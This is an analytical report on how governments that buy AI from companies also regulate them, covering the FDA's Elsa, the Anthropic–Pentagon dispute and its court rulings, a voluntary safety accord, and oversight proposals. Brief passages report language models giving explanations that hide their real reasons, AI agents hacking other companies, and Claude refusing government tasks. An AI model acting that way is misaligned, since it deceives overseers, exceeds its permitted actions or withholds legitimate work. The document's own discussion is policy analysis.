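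*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that the agency kept many of its existing policies and did not make a "fundamental deregulatory shift". Commissioner Makary said that the new guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". He also championed Elsa, the FDA's own AI assistant, so his enthusiasm for AI and his dislike of regulation could explain both the guidance and his support for Elsa. No public record shows FDA officials arguing that a stricter rule would threaten Elsa.

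The FDA's list of authorized devices doesn't settle whether the agency has become soft on language models. By September 2026, it had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, the type of AI that produces text or images and that Elsa runs on. A more lenient regulator might have authorized one by then, but the list doesn't show how many companies applied or what the FDA told them. It also leaves out software that needs no authorization, and the January guidance addresses which software needs it.

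Officials who rely on AI don't necessarily want weaker rules for it. Rojas, who said his department could no longer keep a person involved, also said he "kind of" disagreed with letting AI companies develop without restrictions. He told the same audience that the country should agree on rules for AI, as it had for railroads and nuclear energy. He doesn't write those rules, so he gave up nothing by saying this, but his comments suggest that people who need a technology may want it to be safer.

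Researchers could use the FDA's switch from Claude to Gemini to test whether depending on a supplier makes the agency lenient. If it does, the FDA should have become more lenient toward Google's medical products after March 2026, compared with similar products from other companies. Researchers could compare review times, requests for more data and refusals before and after the switch. Google submits few products, so even a real effect could be hard to detect, but the comparison would be fairer than most because a dispute unrelated to medical devices caused the switch.

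### The case for letting AI govern AI

Some AI systems may be impossible to oversee without AI. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day. If a person takes five minutes to check each one, the regulator would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers to check them all. A random sample of 400 decisions would be enough to estimate the rate of a common error fairly well. But if the system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 decisions, a sample of that size has a 96% chance of containing none. An AI checker could examine all one million decisions, although it would also miss some errors and raise false alarms.

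AI could also help regulators act sooner. Walsh told RAPS that the FDA's fastest studies using its safety monitoring system, Sentinel, took three to four weeks, and that AI could produce them in real time. A regulator that refused to rely on AI would avoid dependence but might leave a drug that is injuring people on the market longer.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, accepts that "AI will have to be a part of the solution to AI's problems". He asks how people can delegate work to systems that may know more than they do and may not share their aims. Legislatures and courts have long had this problem with administrative agencies, so he draws five lessons from administrative law:

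- It is possible to balance an expert's freedom to act against the need to keep it on course.
- Delegation should be limited and come with clear instructions, and people should keep the most important decisions or supervise them closely.
- Overseers who can't judge a decision's substance can still require reasons and check the process.
- The people affected should have a say, both because it is fairer and because they know things the expert does not.
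- Relying on someone with more expertise is sometimes the best choice.

Caputo applies these lessons to the thresholds at which a company must thoroughly evaluate a model's risks. An AI could do the research and propose a threshold under clear instructions, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. An AI could also decide where to send the limited number of experts who search for a model's weaknesses, with people approving any large change. He calls the analysis preliminary and gives no exact rules for when to delegate.

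His third lesson may be the hardest to apply. Courts expect agencies to give their true reasons, not plausible ones invented afterwards, but language models can give plausible reasons for almost anything. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues altered test questions to push models toward particular answers. The models often gave those answers without mentioning the alterations in their explanations. Caputo suggests monitoring a model's written reasoning and examining its internal workings, which he thinks could eventually tell overseers more about an AI's reasons than they can learn about an official's. Whether his comparison holds will depend largely on how well these methods work.

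The comparison also leaves out the supplier. A regulator that uses Gemini or Claude buys from a company it may have to restrain, whereas Congress doesn't buy its agencies from the industries they regulate. Two similar models also share blind spots to a greater extent than most agencies and the businesses they inspect do. Caputo discusses AI whose aims differ from its user's, but not shared errors.

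His safeguards also need officials who understand an AI's proposed threshold well enough to recognize and reject a bad one, and who have the time to work out a better one. The FDA was short of such people when it adopted Elsa, and the Transportation Department was losing them when it turned to Gemini.

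## Governments as customers of the AI companies they regulate

The FDA uses AI from Google while regulating Google's medical products, and the US government as a whole is in a similar position with most large AI companies. Being a customer can lead a government to weaken safeguards in two ways. It may regulate a supplier leniently because a strict rule would disrupt its own offices. It may also use contracts or sanctions to make a supplier remove safeguards that limit what the government itself can do.

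As a customer, a government benefits from rules that make an AI product more accurate or harder to hack, but loses from rules that raise the price or delay the next version. It may lose most from a safeguard that forbids something it wants to do. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with two such safeguards.

### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a human decision.

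At first, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted these limits. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while negotiating a wider rollout of Claude, it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

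Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Judge Rita Lin set out this largely undisputed history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

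On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defense, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

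Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump issued the order that later forced the FDA to replace Claude, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

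### The arguments on each side

The government argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Because nobody can fully inspect a language model, he feared Anthropic could hide biases in it or disable it during a battle.

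Anthropic replied that it could not do the second of these. Once it delivers a model to the Pentagon, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. Amodei had told officials that he had no objection to the operation, and offered to help them move to another supplier.

By August, the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It still argued that the company could secretly alter a future version, and said it no longer trusted the company not to do so.

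The government's conduct makes this fear harder to believe. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national defense in the same meeting where he threatened to ban it. On March 4, the day after he signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, then its newest model.

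The government's better argument was about democratic accountability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

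Whether Anthropic was trying to control the military depends partly on how easily the Pentagon could buy AI elsewhere. A company that refuses to sell its product for two purposes has little control over a customer with other suppliers, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many. But if every capable supplier imposed the same two limits, unelected executives would decide what the military could do with AI.

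Accepting "all lawful uses" also means assuming that existing law sets adequate limits. Anthropic disputed that assumption for surveillance. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that it wrote and can rewrite, so replacing the company's limit with the government's would leave more of the regulation to the Pentagon itself.

### Two courts, two conclusions

Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, and challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the designation before her and most of the wider measures were unlawful. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

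| Issue | California court | Appeals court majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No, the punishment came first | Yes, soon after the decision |
| Evidence that Claude might fail the government | One agency had used the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem | Claude had refused government tasks more than once |

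The second law's broader definition explains part of the disagreement, but the judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court majority, noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had kept expanding their relationship anyway. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down. Katsas therefore concluded that the company's advocacy did not cause the exclusion, according to the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

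Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk. In his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal and applied far beyond military systems. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of the company.

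Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not address free speech. At the hearing in May, her two colleagues had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust were reason enough for the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company that falls out with the government, since all large language models are unpredictable.

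CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position. Government lawyers had described a narrower ban than the one Hegseth announced. They told the California court that the designation would not stop defense contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

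On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

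### How strong this evidence is

The government itself cited its own use of AI as the reason for acting against Anthropic, a link that nobody can show in most cases of weak AI rules. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and the judges who ruled in his favor agreed that he acted because Anthropic would not give it. If Lin is right, the government instead punished the company for defending its limits in public. On either account, Anthropic suffered for keeping a safeguard that constrained the government.

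However, the safeguard was a contract term, not a regulation. The dispute shows a government using its power as a customer to remove limits a company had placed on the government's use of the company's AI. It doesn't show that the government weakened any rule for other users of AI, or that the Pentagon planned to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Officials may have objected on principle to asking a supplier's permission.

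The "any lawful use" clause may matter more than the sanction. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and the Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Even then, the clause would have kept out any company that insisted on limits on how its AI is used. A company that wants defense contracts therefore has a reason to drop its limits before anyone threatens it.

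The disputed uses resemble the automated security and surveillance that worried Bostrom and colleagues. A company's refusal to sell its AI for these uses offers only limited protection, especially if its rivals accept the contract.

### The September accord

Four days after losing the appeal, Amodei was at the White House with executives from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nvidia. On September 29, Trump announced that he and leading technology executives had signed an accord on AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) and Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, the companies agreed to take these steps:

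- develop robust internal controls for their AI systems
- review risks internally
- have independent auditors assess whether the systems work as their designers intended
- work to prevent their AI from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways

The accord is voluntary, and none of these reports mentions a penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies were "going to be policing each other". He was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Competing companies have some reason to expose a rival's failures, but they also share an interest in avoiding the stricter rules that a public scandal could bring.

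On the same day, the administration launched an AI tool meant to make government services easier to use. The program for the launch event listed Google, Meta, SpaceX and the investment firm 8VC as sponsors. Executives from companies that hoped to avoid binding rules met the president on the day their companies helped him launch a product.

The sponsorship looks bad, but no public record connects it to the terms of the accord. Trump had other reasons to want a quick voluntary agreement rather than a binding law, which would have taken Congress much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies, and midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

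The administration had a faster way to make the steps binding, at least for its suppliers. It could have written them into federal contracts, as Hegseth had done with "any lawful use". Instead, it announced the safety measures as promises, while making its own access to AI a condition of doing business. A government that cared only about getting good service as a customer might have done the same, although it would also have wanted AI that does not hack its systems.

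### Vetting new models

The administration had been much stricter in June. Early that month, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for vetting advanced AI models. Before it took effect, the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, which blocked the company from releasing them. It then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. At the end of June, it partly lifted the controls on Anthropic but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

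These actions suggest that governments are not always lenient with suppliers they need. Federal agencies had reportedly begun using an earlier Mythos model in April, and OpenAI was supplying the Pentagon, but the government restricted both companies anyway. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "almost complete moratorium on new releases".

The government's interest as a customer could still have influenced how it intervened. A government can restrict sales of a model to everyone else and keep using it, so it loses much less from a limited release than from a full ban. It may even prefer that its rivals not have the model. There is no direct evidence that officials reasoned this way, and concern about powerful new hacking tools is a simpler explanation.

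Khan said the government was improvising because officials had dismissed the risks and had not hired the experts they needed, leaving an opaque, "almost vibes-based" system. Such a system gives a government more leverage over its suppliers than published rules would, because a company can't tell what will trigger a restriction. Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

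### An investigation of two suppliers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency began the inquiry that summer and was looking for possible violations of that law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

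The FTC inquiry fits the view that a government is not a single actor. But the agency's leaders no longer have much protection from a president who wants a different result, and the inquiry has not yet produced any penalty. It is better evidence that the government will ask its suppliers hard questions than that it will act on the answers.

The inquiry could also serve the second kind of customer interest by putting extra pressure on Anthropic, which had defied the Pentagon. The subpoena to OpenAI makes this less likely, because OpenAI had accepted a Pentagon deal. If the two companies' conduct turned out to be similar but the FTC penalized only Anthropic, retaliation would become a more plausible explanation.

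### Other reasons for light regulation

Ideology explains the Trump administration's early decisions better than the government's interests as a customer do. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order as soon as he returned to office in January 2025. Most of the large purchases came later, including the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic in July and a deal in August to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Trump also tried to stop states from regulating AI, including uses in which the federal government has no stake. But a general dislike of regulation cannot explain the controls of June 2026.

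The administration most openly cites competition with China as its reason, and it titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A government that fears falling behind would avoid burdening its own companies, whether or not it bought from them, and might also restrict exports. But that fear would make it less likely to block releases by two of its leading AI developers, or to try to cut one of them off from every defense contractor.

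Lobbying and donations may also matter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Several other AI executives and investors were among its largest individual donors. These donations could help explain why the accord was voluntary. They didn't spare OpenAI from the restrictions on GPT-5.6, though the company might have faced worse without them.

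Each of these explanations accounts for some leniency toward companies, and none requires the government to use AI itself. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, the government demanded the change specifically for its own use. The American evidence that a government customer removes safeguards is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it protects its suppliers.

### Britain's partnerships

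Britain is a partial test of the ideological explanation because its government came to office promising more AI regulation. In July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. It has since signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services, but no such law has followed.

Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes the British government as increasingly behaving like a customer and business partner of AI companies instead of a regulator. One aim of the government's AI plan is to be "the best state partner" to companies building advanced AI. The government's own tools also depend partly on these companies. Consult, for example, uses an OpenAI model to sort the public's responses to policy proposals.

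The sequence of events fits the idea that Britain went easy on suppliers, but wanting American investment and good relations with Washington could also explain both the delay to the AI bill and the OpenAI agreement. In February 2025, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. That was about five months before the OpenAI agreement, so the agreement can't have caused the original delay.

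Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, also reports that officials call these partnerships "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to develop the tools further, not just use them as sold. The choice of word could matter in practice because procurement usually lets competitors bid and gives officials a chance to set conditions. An informal partnership may do neither, even if the government becomes just as dependent on the company.

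### China and facial recognition

China's government buys surveillance technology, regulates the companies that sell it, and faces no competitive elections. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied what the government and the companies each gain. It combined records of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with data on 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020.

Researchers found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. This suggests that officials wanted the technology for political control as well as ordinary policing.

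It was harder to test whether the technology reduced protest, because places that buy more of it may differ in other ways. The researchers therefore used changes in the weather, which affect how likely people are to protest but don't depend on how much facial recognition an area buys. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of the technology than elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, since those areas may also have hired more police or used other forms of control.

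The contracts benefited the companies as well. In the two years after winning one, facial recognition companies produced about 49% more software products than before. The increase included software for commercial customers, and the companies became more likely to export. However, the number of products is weak evidence of their quality, and governments may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway.

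The study shows how a government and its AI suppliers can strengthen each other, which gives officials a reason to protect that relationship. It did not measure regulation, so it cannot show that Chinese officials went easy on these companies. China is not a lenient regulator in general. Since 2023, it has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to follow strict rules on political content. The state has used its purchases to encourage AI that supports its control, while strictly regulating AI that could threaten it.

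### Using contracts to raise standards

The Pentagon used its buying power against safeguards, but governments can also use theirs to add them. A government that buys AI can require the supplier to test it, report failures and allow audits, without waiting for a legislature to act. Trump used this power for a different purpose in 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality. A government can therefore use contracts to impose whatever it values, whether or not that protects the public.

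For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and read the cities' policies and contract templates where they could. Five of the cities could not build their own AI, so their control over it depended largely on the terms of purchase.

Some cities had begun to ask suppliers for more, using documents adapted from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. One lists questions about how a supplier trained and tested its system. Another, a contract template, requires the supplier to plan for failures, fix them, and let the city monitor and audit the system. Three cities had also set up a separate AI review, in which trained staff assess proposed purchases and can request changes. City employees described rejecting worrying products or negotiating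 improvements.

These methods worked less well when employees did not know what to ask. In one chatbot purchase, nobody discussed the risk that it would give false answers. Suppliers often left out basic information unless a city requested it. Cities had to sign contracts for some systems before they could try them, and several employees regretted the terms after problems appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier found that its contract included only five support calls.

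Many purchases escaped these checks. Cities usually let employees buy cheap products without a formal process, a rule meant to focus attention on the riskiest purchases. But price is a poor guide to the risk of AI. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its maker. In New Orleans, the data company Palantir donated a crime-prediction system.

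The study cannot show how often better contracts prevent harm. The researchers found their first four cities through professional contacts, large cities were overrepresented, and nobody measured whether the systems worked better afterward. It is also unclear whether a city's demands change what a supplier sells to anyone else. A company that makes one product for all its customers may improve it for everyone, or decide that one city's business isn't worth the trouble.

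Cities gain bargaining power by joining forces, which is one purpose of the GovAI Coalition. The federal government has far more bargaining power and could set conditions that even the largest AI companies would find hard to refuse, but it would have to apply them to products its own agencies were eager to use. One city in the study has at least closed the loophole for free products by sending even donated technology through a central review and requiring a contract.

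## Ways to separate or check the two roles

Better contracts can make the AI that governments buy safer, but the government still chooses which terms to demand and whether to enforce them. Most other remedies give some of that power to people with less at stake, such as an independent regulator, a judge, a state attorney general or a private auditor. The rest would limit what a government can do with AI, whoever oversees it.

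### An independent supervisor in Europe

For about 20 years, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has overseen how EU institutions handle personal data. The AI Act also made it the regulator of the AI used by about 80 EU institutions and agencies, including the European Commission. This addresses the problem of government regulating itself, because an institution no longer makes the final decision on whether its own system complies.

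According to its *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026), the EDPS can demand documents, inspect offices without warning, order an institution to withdraw a system and impose fines. Anyone who believes an EU institution's AI breaks the AI Act can complain to the EDPS, according to its online guide, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EDPS also certifies some biometric systems before institutions use them, such as those that identify people at a distance or recognize emotions, although institutions can sometimes do these checks themselves.

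Most duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so the EDPS has little record on AI, but its record on data protection is encouraging. In March 2024, it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection law and ordered the Commission to suspend some transfers of data outside Europe. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also changed its arrangements with Microsoft, and the EDPS closed the case in July 2025. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the investigation a "landmark". The case suggests that an independent supervisor can also counter a government's interest as a customer, since the Commission depended heavily on the product.

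The EDPS has less control over its resources. The European Parliament and the Council, whose AI it oversees, approve its budget and choose its head. A voluntary survey in 2025 found more than 100 AI systems in use or development at EU institutions. The EDPS now expects to supervise hundreds and lists getting enough staff and money among its main challenges. An overstretched regulator might fall below the 72% effectiveness that made separation worthwhile in the illustrative example.

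The EDPS plans to cooperate closely with the institutions it oversees, partly because their main duty is to serve the public rather than make a profit. The pollution study is a reason to doubt that public bodies need less policing. The EDPS also has a dual role. If a biometric system it certified later proves unlawful, it must enforce the law against that system. It says it will separate certification and enforcement internally where necessary.

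EDPS staff can also use an AI tool, GPT@EC, in all their work, including investigations, audits and enforcement, according to a data protection notice (EDPS, 2026). The Commission provides the tool, so an EDPS official could use it to investigate the Commission's own AI. If the EDPS found that GPT@EC broke the law, it might also have to stop its own staff from using it.

That is a conflict of interest, but being allowed to use GPT@EC does not make the EDPS dependent on it. The EDPS did its job for years without the tool and could presumably do so again. The danger will grow if it uses AI to cope with hundreds of systems instead of hiring enough people. It could reduce the risk by not using GPT@EC in cases about the Commission and by having staff do some audits without AI.

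### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

For most of the past century, Congress kept some US regulators independent by putting them under commissions whose members the president could fire only for specific reasons. At the FTC, those reasons were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the FTC's protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

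Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. Because the FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, he concluded that its members must answer to the president, who answers to voters. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Constitution has no provision on removing officials, and that early American views on the subject were much more varied than the majority acknowledged.

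*Trump v. Slaughter* largely prevents Congress from creating an independent federal AI regulator. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed an "independent oversight body" to license AI, and industry leaders endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that supporters must now choose between an agency under the president's control and a system that relies partly on private regulators. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection from removal because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

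Congress can still make an agency harder for one party to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. If three of five members belonged to the president's party, a four-vote requirement would give the minority a veto. But a president who wanted no enforcement against the government's AI suppliers could fire the minority members and leave their seats empty, leaving the commission unable to act.

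Commentators disagree about what the FTC's first major AI policy after the ruling shows about the ruling's effects. Within days of the ruling, the commission asserted that the law against deceptive business practices could override some state AI laws. In *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, Branch (2026), who works for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sees this as an early sign of an agency aligning itself with the White House. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* finds that the policy makes no serious argument for overriding state laws and takes a fairly aggressive view of the FTC's own power over AI models.

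The timing also weakens Branch's case, because in December 2025, six months before the ruling, Trump ordered the FTC to issue the statement. But he had already fired the two Democratic commissioners, and the Court had let him keep them out while the case continued, so the remaining commissioners had good reason to think he could fire them too.

The ruling also has a democratic advantage, because if the president controls every agency, voters know whom to blame when safeguards fail. But that works only if voters hear about the failures, and software that wrongly flags benefit claims rarely decides an election. The nuclear and offshore oil cases also show that separating regulators from conflicting duties has not reliably made them strict.

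### Dossiers, audits and courts

Caputo wants courts to check government AI without having to understand how it works. He makes three proposals, which mainly address self-regulation by government.

The first is a "Model and System Dossier" that an agency would have to compile before relying on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. It would cover:

- what the system decides, and how often staff overrule it
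- where its data came from and what is missing
- how accurate it is, including for different groups of people
- what happened when testers tried to make it fail
- how the agency will notice if it gets worse
- every significant change to the system, and who is responsible for it
- what the supplier lets auditors see

OMB's memorandum already requires some of this. But the dossier would be part of the legal record, so a person who lost benefits could ask a court to overturn the decision because the testing was inadequate. The dossier's section on suppliers would also reduce regulatory dependence by showing where an agency relies on a company's unverified claims.

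The second proposal applies when an agency changes its AI. A final regulation must already be a "logical outgrowth" of the version the public saw, and Caputo applies the same idea to software. If an update materially changes the system's outcomes, reasoning or effects on particular groups, the agency would have to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the likely impact. Minor updates would be exempt.

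Measuring only the overall result would miss important changes. Suppose a system decides a million disability claims a year and approves 38% of them. An update that reversed 50,000 approvals and 50,000 refusals would leave the approval rate unchanged, but 100,000 people would get a different answer. So Caputo would also look at the reasons for decisions and at results for separate groups. The FDA's switch from Claude to Gemini might count as a material change if reviewers relied on Elsa when deciding on a drug.

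The third proposal, "deference to audit", gives agencies a reason to cooperate. If an agency completed its dossier, tested and monitored its system, and had independent auditors verify the work, a court would presume the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors missed. Courts would be more skeptical of an agency that skipped the audit.

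No court has adopted this approach. The closest are the rulings against SyRI and the Arkansas home care algorithm. A dossier might have revealed the Arkansas software's mistakes without a lawsuit, but only if the agency had tested it honestly.

Caputo suggests audit units inside agencies and a central review of high-impact systems, perhaps at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). He also suggests outside checks by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and by inspectors general, who investigate misconduct and waste at each agency. OMB would have a conflict of interest, because it is also responsible for speeding up the government's use of AI. Inspectors general are vulnerable to dismissal, and Trump fired about 17 of them in his first week back in office in 2025. GAO is better protected because it works for Congress.

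Caputo admits that his plan could become one more layer of paperwork. He argues that agencies can reuse one audit across many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the systems it covers. He writes that the proposal fails if this is false. Audits can also be superficial, and the multitask theory predicts that agencies will aim to pass them with as little effort as possible.

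*The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, argues that courts and legislatures lack the capacity and insight to hold agencies to account for their algorithms, so agencies' own internal rules deserve more attention. Internal rules can draw on knowledge that judges lack, but relying on them leaves agencies to check themselves, and agencies have a poor record of following the federal AI rules they already have.

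### States as a rival power

When the federal government won't act against an AI company, state attorneys general can sue it under state consumer protection laws without approval from the FTC or the White House. This addresses the federal government's conflict of interest as a customer of AI companies, because a state loses little if a lawsuit disrupts the Pentagon's supply of AI.

Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI was also a federal supplier, so the suits show that states can sue a company that has contracts with Washington. But the suits concern harm to consumers, and winning them would not impose safeguards on the federal government's own systems. States generally can't regulate how federal agencies operate, although they can sue an agency that breaks federal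 law.

The federal government may also try to take this power away. Branch notes that the FTC has traditionally worked alongside state enforcers, and that the FTC Act describes some of its remedies as additions to those in state law. The Supreme Court has said that agencies have no special authority to declare state laws invalid unless Congress gives it to them. The FTC's policy statement is therefore a weak way to override state laws, but an act of Congress would be a strong one.

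States also both regulate AI and use it, as the Arkansas case shows. An attorney general who sues a chatbot company may be slower to challenge software that saves the state money. State lawsuits are most useful against companies whose products matter more to the federal government than to the states.

### Auditors who work for the legislature

GAO, which does not answer to the president, can examine how federal agencies use AI. Only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term. *Slaughter* concerned executive officials, so it did not directly change this arrangement.

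GAO's independence limits its power. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove cannot exercise executive power. GAO can inspect a system and publish what it finds, but the ruling means it can't order an agency to switch the system off. Its 2023 criticism of agencies' AI inventories, for example, did not prevent large gaps in the 2025 inventory.

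Publicity works better if legislators follow up on it. Caputo describes Congress as "structurally incapable" of overseeing the administration, because its members have little time and its staff can't match the agencies' specialists. He proposes giving them an AI assistant that could search the record behind a new rule and show, for example, how its estimated benefits would change under different assumptions. GAO or another congressional office could maintain it. The assistant would save legislators time but also make them rely on AI, and it could miss the same problems as the agency's model.

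It also wouldn't make legislators more willing to conduct oversight. Caputo accepts that members of Congress may avoid oversight because it hurts them politically, or because they would rather blame an agency when something goes wrong. Members of the president's party also have a reason to overlook failures in a program he supports.

### Licensed private regulators

Private regulators could help governments that lack the skills to oversee AI. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the goals of regulation and license private firms to meet them. In hiring, for example, a government might prohibit AI that discriminates. A firm that showed that its methods could prevent discrimination would receive a license, and employers using AI would have to buy its services. The firm could then write detailed rules, monitor employers' systems automatically and penalize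 violations.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition among licensed firms to encourage better methods of oversight, which they doubt governments would develop themselves. One firm could also work in many countries. When they proposed this, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark with Anthropic, two companies that such a system might regulate.

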